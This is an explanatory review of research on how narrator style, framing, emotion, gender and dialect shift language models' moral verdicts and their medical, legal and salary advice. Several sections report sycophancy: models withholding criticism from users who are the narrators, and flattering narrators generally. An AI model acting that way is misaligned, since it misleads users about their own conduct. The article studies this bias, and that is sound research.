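The format of the task can also affect verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the label instead of after it, 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts changed. This figure is not directly comparable with the 24.3% for point of view, because the 100 posts behind it were chosen to include equal numbers of each main verdict, so the sample has more of the verdicts that change easily. Still, the result suggests that new labels and a new question may plausibly have produced much of the point-of-view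 effect. The study could have checked this with a simple control, giving the models the original posts with the neutral question, but it did not include one.

The third-person versions also changed the style somewhat. The instructions asked for "clear and neutral language", and the narrator's "cuz" disappeared from a post about a gaming chair. But the experiment also changed the narrator, removed the forum's vocabulary and introduced new labels, so it can't show how many verdicts the change in style affected, if any.

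### Taking the labels away

Most people who describe a quarrel to a chatbot don't give it five labels to choose from. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also gave the models posts with no instructions and had another model classify the replies. The share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone was 38.2% with the usual prompt but only 9.2% without instructions. The classifier found no verdict in about a fifth of the uninstructed replies to unaltered posts. It was more likely than human raters to reach that conclusion, so some of these replies may have hinted at a verdict.

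The models generally became more lenient when the format changed. In total, 1,715 verdicts flipped from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 395 flipped the other way. A style audit that uses the forum's labels may therefore find effects that seldom appear in ordinary conversations, where models are reluctant to blame the narrator in any style. It could also miss subtler effects, such as a model comforting some narrators more warmly than others while clearing them all.

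Models that reason at length before answering were hardly more stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three formats with labels for 69.2% of posts with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so for 61.3% of posts, and the standard version for 58.6%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more stable.

### Is it the user's own story?

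A model might judge a story differently if the person asking is also the person in it. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested seven models on 200 posts from the same forum. They first asked each model to comment on "the narrator's actions", then sent the same post as an ordinary user's message. When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, it often withheld that judgment from the user. The share of judgments withheld ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-5 at 40.6%. Changes in the other direction were rare.

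The story was identical in both conditions, so the moral information did not change. However, the researchers asked for an evaluation in the first condition and for nothing in the second. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models also stopped blaming narrators without instructions, so part of what Li and colleagues attribute to flattery may be what models do when nobody asks them to judge.

Tone is a less serious problem for this study because Li and colleagues recorded only whether a reply implied that the user had acted wrongly. Tone can distort other measures. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) rewrote people's replies to forum posts to engage more considerately with the poster, while still telling the poster that they were wrong. The rewritten replies scored as more sycophantic on several common measures of flattery.

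The second part of their experiment is cleaner because they changed only one thing: they told the model that the user had recently been feeling sad, lonely, distressed, angry, content, optimistic or joyful. Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld criticism 17 to 25 percentage points more often, depending on the emotion. The average increase across the models was 12.9 points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. A user's recent loneliness may be a good reason to criticize gently, but it seldom bears on who was at fault.

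If models infer vulnerability from the way people write, a narrator who sounds very young or upset might get a softer answer than one who sounds like a confident professional. Li and colleagues always stated the emotion outright, so their results don't show whether writing style has this effect.

### Changing a username to "Me"

In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton ran the cleanest test of whether it matters who is telling the story, because they changed almost no text. They used arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended with one editor personally attacking another. They replaced one editor's username with "Me" wherever it labelled a comment or appeared among the answer options, and left the comments unchanged. They asked four models which editor's behavior was more problematic.

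With ordinary usernames, the models picked the attacker 66.7% of the time. When the attacker was "Me", this fell to 58.5%. When the researchers hid the final attack, the same label lowered the figure from 48.2% to 38.3%. The label also made the models less accurate when asked who had made the attack, but hardly changed their answers about whether an attack had happened.

The effect differed sharply between models. When the attack was visible, Llama-3.1-8B blamed the attacker 19.6 points less often and Qwen2.5-7B 18.2 points less often, but the drop was only 3.1 points for Mistral-7B and 2.1 points for GPT-4.1-mini. Most of the average effect therefore comes from two small models, so it would be unwise to assume that current chatbots have a bias close to 8 points.

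Models identified the attacker more often when an innocent editor was labelled "Me", but probably only because they avoided blaming "Me". When only two people are arguing, a model that does this will pick the attacker by elimination. Farzi and colleagues found that the improvement was 13.1 points in conversations between two editors and had disappeared in conversations between six.

These results fit models' general tendency to favor the narrator. But the researchers never varied how the editors wrote, and the label "Me" does not indicate a person's age, dialect or schooling.

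### Picnics, foul smells and other distractions

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* used 30 short texts about mildly pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences, such as a picnic, getting ready for work, or a bad smell. The researchers put these texts in the model's instructions and then asked it to judge 250 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. The texts had nothing to do with the quarrels, so an ideal judge would give the same verdicts with or without them.

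The probability that a model gave a particular verdict changed by as much as 28 percentage points on average. This figure ignores whether the probability went up or down, so it measures instability, not harshness. The researchers found no consistent direction across models on the forum posts. But on much shorter situations from another dataset, unpleasant texts made the models more likely to answer "It's wrong", by 48 points for the most sensitive model, Gemma 3 4B.

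The researchers suggest that the effect of mood becomes less predictable in long posts, which already contain many irrelevant details. If so, the effects of style seen in one-sentence tests might also become less predictable in full accounts. However, three of the four models were very small, and GPT-4.1, the only large one, was less sensitive than the others.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to it. In one case, a small Qwen model's written reasoning linked an earlier experience with a messy roommate to the decision at hand and suggested that the user might be in a bad mood. A model that draws connections like this could also treat a narrator's slang or spelling as a clue to what kind of person they are.

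### Joy, anger and remorse

A narrator's own feelings, by contrast, can be morally relevant. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 short descriptions of contested behavior, originally from the forum, and had GPT-5.1 add a positive emotion to one version of each and a negative emotion to another. For example, a narrator who bought a purebred puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter was "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

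| Rater | Change with a positive emotion | Change with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four human annotators (100 situations) | +0.20 | +0.25 |

The most capable models barely responded to the emotions, and the two most sensitive models in the table have only 8 billion parameters each. Saim and Jiang found a similar pattern with claims about what people deserve. Adding an emotion reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1.

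Saim and Jiang describe the emotions as separate from the act being judged, which is hard to accept for many of the examples. Some of the templates began "Out of [emotion]", and a parent who cuts off a daughter's internet access out of anger has a worse motive than one who does it out of fear for her. Even from "feeling joy", a reader may infer that a narrator is indifferent to someone else's distress. A model that never responded to such cues would miss morally relevant information.

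The effects of individual emotions fit this view better than they fit a simple split between positive and negative emotions. Remorse, though unpleasant, made an act more acceptable to the models, and relief could make an act less acceptable. Saim and Jiang suggest that relief implies the narrator expected trouble and so knew the act was wrong. If remorse helps narrators, that also supports the idea that the claims of innocence in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewrites backfired partly because the rewrites deleted signs of regret.

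Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not share the models' bias. Their evidence is thin, since they had only four annotators. One rated acts with negative emotions 0.26 points lower than the originals, and another rated them 0.85 points higher.

Emotion can therefore confound tests of style. Formal prose can sound cold and *i was like nah* can sound offhand, so a model that assigns more blame to either narrator may be responding to the apparent feeling rather than the style itself.

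### Pronouns and gender

In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) started with 550 one-sentence claims such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard". They made 26 variants of each by changing the pronoun, replacing it with a name, or adding phrases such as "as a woman". Nine models labelled all 14,850 sentences as fair or unfair.

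The models were generally most likely to call a claim fair in the third person and least likely in the second person. For Grok 4 Fast, the strongest model in the study, "fair" was 7.0 percentage points less common with "you" than with "I", and 5.3 points more common with the third person than with "I". The pronoun may matter this much because it changes whose claim it is. Someone who says they deserve a raise is arguing in their own interest, unlike someone who says it about a colleague. Fernandes and colleagues instead attribute the low rate for "you" to the training data, where sentences addressed to "you" often appear in warnings and confrontations.

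Gender had a more troubling effect. Every model judged claims about men fair less often than identical claims about women. The gap ranged from 2.4 percentage points for the smallest DeepSeek model to 14.0 for Gemma 2 27B. Models generally judged claims about non-binary people fair most often, and GPT-4o did so 9.8 points more often than for claims about men. The paper reports identical gender gaps for Grok 4 and Llama 3.1 8B, which is probably a mistake, so the largest gaps reported for those two models are best ignored.

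The wording may have suggested that a person's gender affects whether their hard work deserves a raise, although it doesn't. A sentence that begins "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise" is unusual, and a reader might suspect that the employer had discriminated against them. Fernandes and colleagues also named the gender, and models can react very differently to a group's name than to its way of speaking, as Hofmann and colleagues found for African Americans.

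Verdicts on full forum posts also show signs of a gender pattern. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 4,000 posts as part of ELEPHANT, their framework for measuring how much models flatter users. When the crowd had blamed the narrator, the models agreed more often than average if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and wrongly cleared the narrator more often if it mentioned a husband or boyfriend. Since most narrators with wives or girlfriends are men, the models may have been harder on men than on women.

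Cheng and colleagues did not rewrite any posts, so other differences could explain this. Posts that mention husbands may describe different kinds of quarrel from posts that mention wives, and the crowd's blame may have been clearer in one group. Posts that mentioned rent or a mother also led to more mistaken acquittals, which suggests that the subject of the quarrel matters. Swapping "husband" for "wife" in the same posts would be a better test, although the swap could still change how a reader imagines a physical threat or a division of housework.

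The gender pattern could also confound tests of dialect and age. If a model associates AAE with men, or teenage slang with girls, a shift in blame could come from the narrator's assumed gender. Stating the narrator's gender in every version would make this less likely.

### Translation, and the test that is missing

Translating a story, or changing its presentation in other ways, can also alter or even reverse a model's moral judgment, according to earlier work that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite. But a different language may imply different social norms, so a model that judges a quarrel with a mother-in-law differently in Hindi and in English might be applying the norms that each group of readers expects.

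No published study appears to have retold moral dilemmas in styles associated with different ages, dialects or levels of education and recorded who got the blame. Researchers have studied how grammatical errors affect moral ratings, but errors alone don't reproduce any group's way of writing. To fill this gap, people who use each style could retell a few thousand contested posts, and several current models could judge every version using the same question and labels.

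## Grammatical errors, moral ratings and model internals

A narrator who misspells words or mixes up verb forms may look poorly educated. If models judged people more harshly for this, they would rate an act as worse when the sentence describing it contained more errors. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this, though it was designed to test whether models confuse different kinds of goodness, such as the goodness of a deed and the correctness of a sentence.

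### Seventeen acts with rising numbers of errors

Cho and colleagues began with 17 sentences, each describing one act by the speaker. Seven of the acts were good, three were neutral and seven were bad. The researchers then wrote three more versions of each sentence, with one error, two or three errors, and at least four errors, which made 68 sentences in all. One group of people rated the morality of the acts from −10 to +10, and a separate group rated the grammar on the same scale. Here are the average ratings for two of the acts:

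| Sentence | Errors | Morality | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 0 | 9.05 | 8.88 |
| I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes. | 4 or more | 8.66 | −7.00 |
| I stole medication from an elderly patient in my care. | 0 | −8.59 | 8.52 |
| I steals many medications from elderly patients under me cares last weeks secretly. | 4 or more | −8.42 | −5.61 |

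People's moral ratings were almost unrelated to their grammar ratings. Across all 68 sentences, the correlation between the two was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Some of the errors changed the story, though. A sentence about testifying against corruption "despite threats to my family" scored 5.35 for morality, but its most garbled version scored 2.09. That version says "despite threating my family", which sounds as if the speaker made the threats. The garbled versions of some bad acts also gained words such as "secretly" and "evilly". People's moral ratings fell by an average of 0.4 points from the correct version of an act to the most garbled one, and the corruption sentence accounts for nearly half of that drop. The ratings therefore give little evidence that errors alone made people think worse of an act.

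### Which rating is distorted?

Cho and colleagues gave the same sentences to more than 30 models and asked for one kind of rating at a time. In eleven models, all open-weight, the moral and grammar ratings tended to rise and fall together. The correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba. Cho and colleagues write that "greater grammatical error predicted worse moral ratings", which sounds as if the errors made the acts seem worse.

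But a correlation between two ratings doesn't reveal which of them is off. For that, each has to be compared with what people said:

| Model | Moral ratings and human moral ratings | Moral ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
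| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

Qwen's moral ratings correlate almost perfectly with people's moral ratings (0.97) and hardly at all with people's grammar ratings (0.05). The 0.05 is no evidence that grammatical errors affected Qwen's moral ratings, because people's own moral and grammar ratings correlate just as much. Qwen's grammar ratings are distorted, because they follow the morality of the act (0.43) as well as the grammar. If all the distortion were in the grammar ratings, Qwen's moral and grammar ratings should correlate at roughly 0.97 × 0.43 ≈ 0.42, which is most of the observed 0.46.

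For example, *I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult* contains no errors, but people rated its grammar 8.22 and Qwen rated it −3.77. By contrast, the number of errors had no statistically significant effect on moral ratings in any of the 31 models for which Cho and colleagues report this test.

The most capable models in the table rated grammar almost as people did. Cho and colleagues found the confusion only in open models, but GPT-3.5, an old closed model, has the highest figure in the last column. When the researchers had the eleven affected models reason step by step before rating, the correlation was no longer significant in any of them. Giving the models a few rated examples instead strengthened the correlation in ten of the eleven.

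The researchers also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that bad acts and bad grammar might both be rare in the training text, but Qwen's ratings still correlated at 0.49 after the researchers adjusted for how predictable each sentence was. The second was that the models might mark down anything unpleasant, but morally neutral scenes, which ranged from a hot bath to a decomposing rat, produced an average correlation of 0.18, half the average for moral and immoral acts.

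This direction of influence can mislead anyone who studies style and blame. If a model describes the narrators it blames as inarticulate, it may have rated their writing lower because of what they did, so the description alone doesn't show that their poor writing counted against them.

### What this says about seeming uneducated

The result is mildly reassuring for the writer of the misspelled car story. Models seem able to detect that a sentence is badly written without rating the act as worse, at least when someone asks them only to rate the act.

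The test was not very sensitive, however, because it compared groups of different acts rather than each act with its own garbled version. The large differences between acts could therefore hide a small effect of errors. By a rough calculation, errors could have lowered Qwen's ratings by about a point on the 20-point scale without the test detecting it. A drop of that size might change who gets the blame in a close case.

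Few of the acts were close cases. Planning an attack on a crowd is terrible however the sentence is written, and its rating has almost no room to fall. Hardly anyone would see a moral dilemma in the three neutral acts, which were watching television instead of going to an optional work event, buying an unnecessary phone and taking the elevator. A single sentence also offers little reason to doubt the writer's word, while a longer account like the car story might offer more.

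The errors also don't resemble the writing of any particular group. An AAE speaker would also find *I donating me kidney* wrong, because the dialect never drops *am*, though the sentence may look a little like AAE. Some of the milder errors are more realistic, such as *they was*, which many English dialects have. When the researchers put it into the sentence about the abandoned children, people's grammar rating fell from 8.22 to 0.14, and their moral rating rose slightly, from −9.57 to −8.89.

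### Finding a moral direction inside a model

Ratings show only what a model finally answers. To look for the same confusion earlier in the process, Cho and colleagues examined the model's activations. A model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which it revises in one layer after another. The researchers searched these numbers for a pattern that separates good acts from bad ones:

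1. They gave the model 48 new sentences about very good acts, such as smuggling clean water into a war zone, and 48 about very bad ones, such as setting off a tsunami with a nuclear bomb.
2. At each layer, they recorded the activations at the last token of each sentence and averaged them separately for the good and bad acts.
3. They subtracted the bad average from the good one and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gave a direction, *d*, that points from bad acts towards good ones.
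4. For each of the 68 test sentences, with activations *x*, they calculated the projection *d · x*. To do this, one multiplies each number in *d* by the matching number in *x* and adds up the results. A higher total means that the sentence lies further towards the good acts.

Suppose a model has only two numbers per token. If good acts average (5, 2) and bad acts average (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0) and the direction is (1, 0). A sentence at (3, 4) then has a moral projection of 3, because the second number doesn't affect the projection.

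Cho and colleagues found a grammar direction in the same way, by contrasting sentences such as *I go to the store* and *I goes to the store*. They also checked that the moral direction ranked 464 other scenarios much as people did and had no significant relation to irrelevant qualities, such as the size of animals.

At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the projections of the 68 sentences onto the grammar and moral directions had a correlation of 0.75. As in the ratings, the morality of the act affected a sentence's position on the grammar direction, but errors did not significantly affect its position on the moral direction.

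The appendix shows that errors significantly affected the moral projection in other layers, including each of Qwen's last seven and the last 17 of Mistral Small 24B. Part of this may be an artifact of the method, because many of the most garbled sentences end in an extra word such as "yesterday" or "ago", and the researchers took their measurements at the last token. If the effect is real, errors change the model's moral representation, but too little to show up in its ratings of clear-cut acts. It is unknown whether such a small change could alter the verdict in a close case.

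### Removing the moral direction, or reversing it

Two directions can lie close together without either influencing the model's answers. Cho and colleagues therefore altered the activations while the model was working, a technique called directional ablation:

new *x* = *x* − α(*d · x*)*d*.

Setting α to 1 removes the moral component, so the sentence at (3, 4) moves to (0, 4). Setting α to 2 reverses the component, so the sentence moves to (−3, 4). Removal did not reliably change the models' moral ratings, so the published results come from reversal, which the researchers call double ablation. They applied it to one layer at a time.

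Reversing the moral direction in Qwen's middle layers reduced the match between its moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68 on a set of moral scenarios. The model evidently still used other moral information. The reversal also moved its grammar ratings closer to people's. This is better evidence than a correlation that moral information affects grammar ratings, because the researchers changed the moral information themselves. Changing the grammar direction had less effect on moral ratings.

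It is a little strange that reversal helped. If good acts had been raising the grammar ratings, one might expect reversal to make good acts look badly written. The reversed component may have cancelled moral information that the model carried elsewhere, but the experiment does not test this. Cho and colleagues do not recommend suppressing morality as a remedy, because it could do other damage.

The same tools could be applied to dialect, which is clearly encoded in models' activations. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of nine open models as they answered reasoning problems in SAE and AAE. It identified the dialect with at least 99% accuracy in every model. Accuracy was still at least 86% when Yang fed the text to the models letter by letter, so that differences in tokenization could not reveal the dialect.

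A classifier can find information that a model never uses, so detecting dialect in a model's internals doesn't show that it affects the model's answers, let alone its moral verdicts. A more informative experiment would project AAE and SAE versions of the same quarrel onto the moral direction. If the AAE versions consistently fell nearer the bad acts, the next step would be to reverse that difference and see whether the verdicts changed.

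### Reward models and AAE

A chatbot could also pick up a preference for one style from the reward model used to train it. A reward model typically learns to score replies from people's choices between two replies to the same message. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, so any bias in the scores can affect its behavior.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 such models. Five were chatbots trained directly on people's choices, without a separate scoring model, and the researchers calculated their preferences from the probabilities they gave each reply. The test used 1,843 examples, each with a message, a better reply and a worse one. Software converted all three texts into AAE with ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that imitate pronunciation. The researchers then counted how often each model scored the better reply higher.

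All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by four percentage points on average and seven at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, the message asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The model preferred a refusal when the message was in standard English, but preferred the reply "1234" when it was in AAE.

That example also reveals a weakness in the test. The rules left "1234" unchanged but filled the long refusal with odd spellings such as "deh owner of deh device". The model may have scored the refusal lower because of its spelling, not because it misjudged what was safe. In another example, the rules deleted *is* from the answer to a division problem, leaving "45 divided ba 9 5", and the model preferred the wrong answer, "22.5", though a person might have hesitated too. The four points therefore combine a bias against AAE with a penalty for text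 that few AAE speakers would write.

The researchers also compared the scores each model gave to the same text in the two dialects. With the software's versions, all 17 models preferred standard English, with standardized differences from 0.44 to 1.03. With 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models preferred standard English, nine preferred AAE and two showed no clear preference. This test also has problems, because most of the texts were tweets, which the models had to score without any message to reply to. Still, the results for human-written texts make it hard to maintain that reward models generally dislike AAE.

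Yang's later results are also mixed. Reward models scored isolated AAE-only tokens higher than SAE-only tokens, but they often penalized AAE in full reasoning texts, depending on the model and the task. This inconsistency is likely due partly to a lack of AAE examples in the models' training data. Mire and colleagues estimated how closely that data resembled AAE, using a classifier that Blodgett and colleagues built from tweets. The average scores were between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAE texts.

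### From scoring replies to blaming narrators

When the user's message was in AAE, all 17 models gave higher scores to replies in standard English than to replies in the software's AAE. Mire and colleagues see this as a harm because it treats white speakers' English as the norm. However, they cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A chatbot can reply to everyone in standard English and still judge them all by the same criteria.

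Moral verdicts would be at risk if the narrator's dialect changed which *verdict* the reward model preferred. Suppose it scores two replies to the car story, one clearing the narrator and one blaming the narrator, both in standard English. These scores are invented:

| Version of the story | Reply that clears the narrator | Reply that blames the narrator | Advantage of clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
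| SAE | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| AAE | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Both scores are lower for the AAE story. That alone would do little harm, because a chatbot has no control over which messages it receives, and training depends mainly on how the possible replies to the same message compare. But clearing the narrator also has a smaller advantage in the AAE story, so training would push the chatbot less strongly toward clearing someone who writes in AAE.

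Mire and colleagues did not test this. Their main accuracy test changed the dialect of the messages and replies together, and they did not score opposing verdicts on the same quarrel. A reward model could also be less accurate on AAE messages without scoring blaming replies higher. Training would then make the chatbot's verdicts on AAE stories less reliable but not harsher. The experiment in the table would distinguish between a bias toward blame and a loss of accuracy, and it needs only a set of quarrels in both dialects and two fixed replies to each. Outsiders could run it on open reward models like the ones Mire and colleagues used, which have at most about 20 billion parameters, but only the developers can run it on the private reward models used to train the most popular chatbots.

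## Style effects on medical, legal and salary advice

A narrator's style is arguably relevant to a model's verdict on a quarrel, since it may reveal coldness or a lack of remorse, but it is much harder to argue that style should change practical advice. A person who has had a fever for three weeks should see a doctor however they describe it, and a tenant's spelling doesn't change the law on evictions. Several teams have therefore tested whether writing style and other signs of identity change models' answers to medical, legal and salary questions. They agree that the answers change but disagree about how much and about whether models infer who is asking.

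### Typos and "wow" in messages to a doctor

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered a little over 200 patient messages in nine ways. Some of the messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions, and GPT-4 wrote the others as questions from cancer patients. A small model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote each message in "uncertain" language, with hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe", and in "colorful" language, with exclamations such as "wow" and intensifiers such as "really". It also swapped or removed the patient's gender. Software made the other five changes, which included inserting wrong letters at 3% of positions and adding stray spaces. The researchers intended the typos and spaces to represent patients with limited English or little computer experience.

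Four models answered every version: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. Llama-3-8B then classified each answer by whether it told the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or other resource. The researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when a model simply answered the original message again, so the figures below are already above the noise floor. They are percentage points for the advice to stay at home:

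| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to "stay at home" | Changed to seeking care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Stray spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
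| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

The last column is the first minus the second, calculated before rounding, and is valid only if both rates cover the same cases. Gourabathina and colleagues emphasize the middle column, because wrongly telling a sick person to stay at home is the more dangerous mistake. But much of the advice moved towards care instead. Colorful language, which disrupted the advice most, pushed about as many patients towards care as away from it. Typos mostly pushed patients towards care, and their effect on "stay at home" advice was not statistically significant. Lower-case text is the clearest exception, because nearly all the extra changes it caused were towards staying at home.

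The advice on seeing a clinician shifted more consistently in one direction, against a visit. For seven of the nine alterations, the number of cases in which a model stopped recommending a visit rose further above its level in the reruns than the total number of changes did, so changes in favor of a visit must have become rarer. However, Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the models are brittle, not that any particular style reliably reduces care.

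Women generally fared worse than men. With stray spaces in the messages, the models made about 7% more errors for women, and under most of the alterations they more often wrongly stopped advising women to see a clinician. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed the gender markers and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed. However, the men and women had written about different illnesses, so the gaps may not be due to gender. The averages for swapped gender can't show whether they are, because they combine men changed to women with women changed to men.

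In a separate test on 1,333 medical cases, the alterations lowered the models' diagnostic accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Alterations as different as capital letters and a swapped gender had nearly the same effect, so part of the drop may come from something all the altered runs shared rather than from any one style.

The tone of a message may also be medically relevant. Hedges make a patient's report less definite, as they did the testimony about the ambulance, and a careful doctor might react to them too.

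### Checking the models against physicians

The same group (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues) later had ten physicians judge original and altered cases for *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026). No physician saw two versions of the same case. This time GPT-4o rewrote the cases, and five models gave recommendations. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians on 91.7% of the original decisions, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the patient's language was colorful. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 15.9 points.

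The researchers then kept only the cases in which most physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions. This removed many of the faulty rewrites, because physicians would often have changed their recommendation if a rewrite had changed something medically important. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points across two changes of tone and two of gender, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13.0. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, but a small change was expected because the researchers had selected cases on which the physicians were stable.

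Unlike in the first study, most models erred by recommending more care than the physicians thought necessary, and the rewrites often made this worse. The two studies used different models and rewrites, so their results may not contradict each other, but the 2025 results don't show that an unusual style generally leads models to send patients home.

### Real conversations before identical questions

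Artificial rewrites can't show whether how real people write makes a difference. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used 8,011 real conversations between about 1,400 people and various chatbots. They came from PRISM, a dataset that records each participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education and other traits. The researchers placed every conversation before each of more than 500 questions, as if the user had chatted for a while and then asked, for instance, whether a two-day headache called for a doctor. Each question's wording stayed the same across conversations. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered with yes, no or a salary figure.

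A doctor had checked that the right answers to the medical questions did not depend on the user's demographic traits. The models' answers nonetheless differed:

- **Ethnicity:** both models recommended lower starting salaries to non-white users than to white users, but were more likely to advise most non-white groups to seek medical attention.
- **Gender:** Llama recommended higher salaries to women than to men and gave them more legally favorable answers, while both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for government benefits.
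- **Age:** the models were less likely to send older users to a doctor for the same symptoms, and recommended lower salaries to them.

No group was consistently worse off. The paper reports that, for some groups and topics, the models answered more than half of the questions differently. It counts answers as different if the gap was statistically significant, even if it was small. Each question appeared in thousands of conversations, so a model that is one percentage point more likely to say yes to women could count as answering nearly every question differently. The largest average salary gap was just over $400 a year.

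The other gaps were also small. The researchers report them as differences in log odds, and their charts for gender and ethnicity mostly range from about -0.1 to 0.1. A difference of 0.1 raises a model's chance of giving a particular answer from 50% to 52.5%. For the medical and legal questions, the researchers chose the versions on which each model was least certain, where small influences have the most effect.

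The paper's title attributes the differences to how people talk, but the experiment doesn't separate this from what they talked about. Kearney and colleagues controlled for whether participants had been told to discuss their values, something controversial or anything they liked, but not for the topics participants then chose.

### How large the differences are, and the effect of topic

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, repeated much of this experiment and measured the size of the gaps. They added 26,521 conversations from a second dataset and recorded the models' actual answers, whereas Kearney and colleagues had used the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B.

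Statistically significant salary gaps between the two most different groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. For the yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 answers in 50. By contrast, salary recommendations from two individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

To explain these individual differences, the researchers tried to predict each model's answers from the users' demographic traits and from the conversation's topic, emotional tone, readability and many other features. Topic was generally the best predictor. The models recommended higher salaries after a conversation about luxury travel and lower ones after a conversation about budgeting or looking for a job. They were also more likely to tell users to see a doctor if the users had been talking about their pets, though the reason isn't obvious.

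A simpler comparison used pairs of users. The table gives the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to the two members of a pair:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different demographic groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds about $180 to the difference, while changing the group adds $3 or $14. But even two people from the same group who discussed the same topic received recommendations almost $1,500 apart, so most of the variation comes from something else. The PRISM topics are broad, and two conversations about travel can have little in common.

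Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that topic explains much of the gap between groups, because groups prefer different topics. The newer dataset also supports this. Most participants there started from a ready-made opening message, which gave them less freedom to choose a topic, and only 28% of the group comparisons were significant, against 48% in PRISM. But when the researchers added topic to their statistical model, the influence of demographic traits fell by only about 14%. Topic is a better guide than group membership to the advice a person will get, but it doesn't account for most of the small gaps that remain between groups.

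These results do not show that style is harmless, because the conversations came before the question, which was always in standard English. When someone describes a quarrel in dialect, the text that the model has to judge is itself in dialect.

### Four ways of signalling race

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to ask Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2 for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled that a user was Black or white with a first name, an explicit label or a real earlier conversation. A fourth cue, used only for Black users, was a translation of the question into African American English (AAE).

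If all four signals simply told the model that the user was Black, they should change the same answers in the same way. To test this, the researchers took each question and subtracted the answer without any signal from the answer with it. This gave a list of changes for each signal, and they calculated how closely the lists matched:

| Lists of changes compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black names from two different sources | 0.99 |
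| Black users' conversations from two datasets | 0.92 |
| Black names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Black users' conversations and other signals | 0.70 |
| AAE and other signals | 0.49 |

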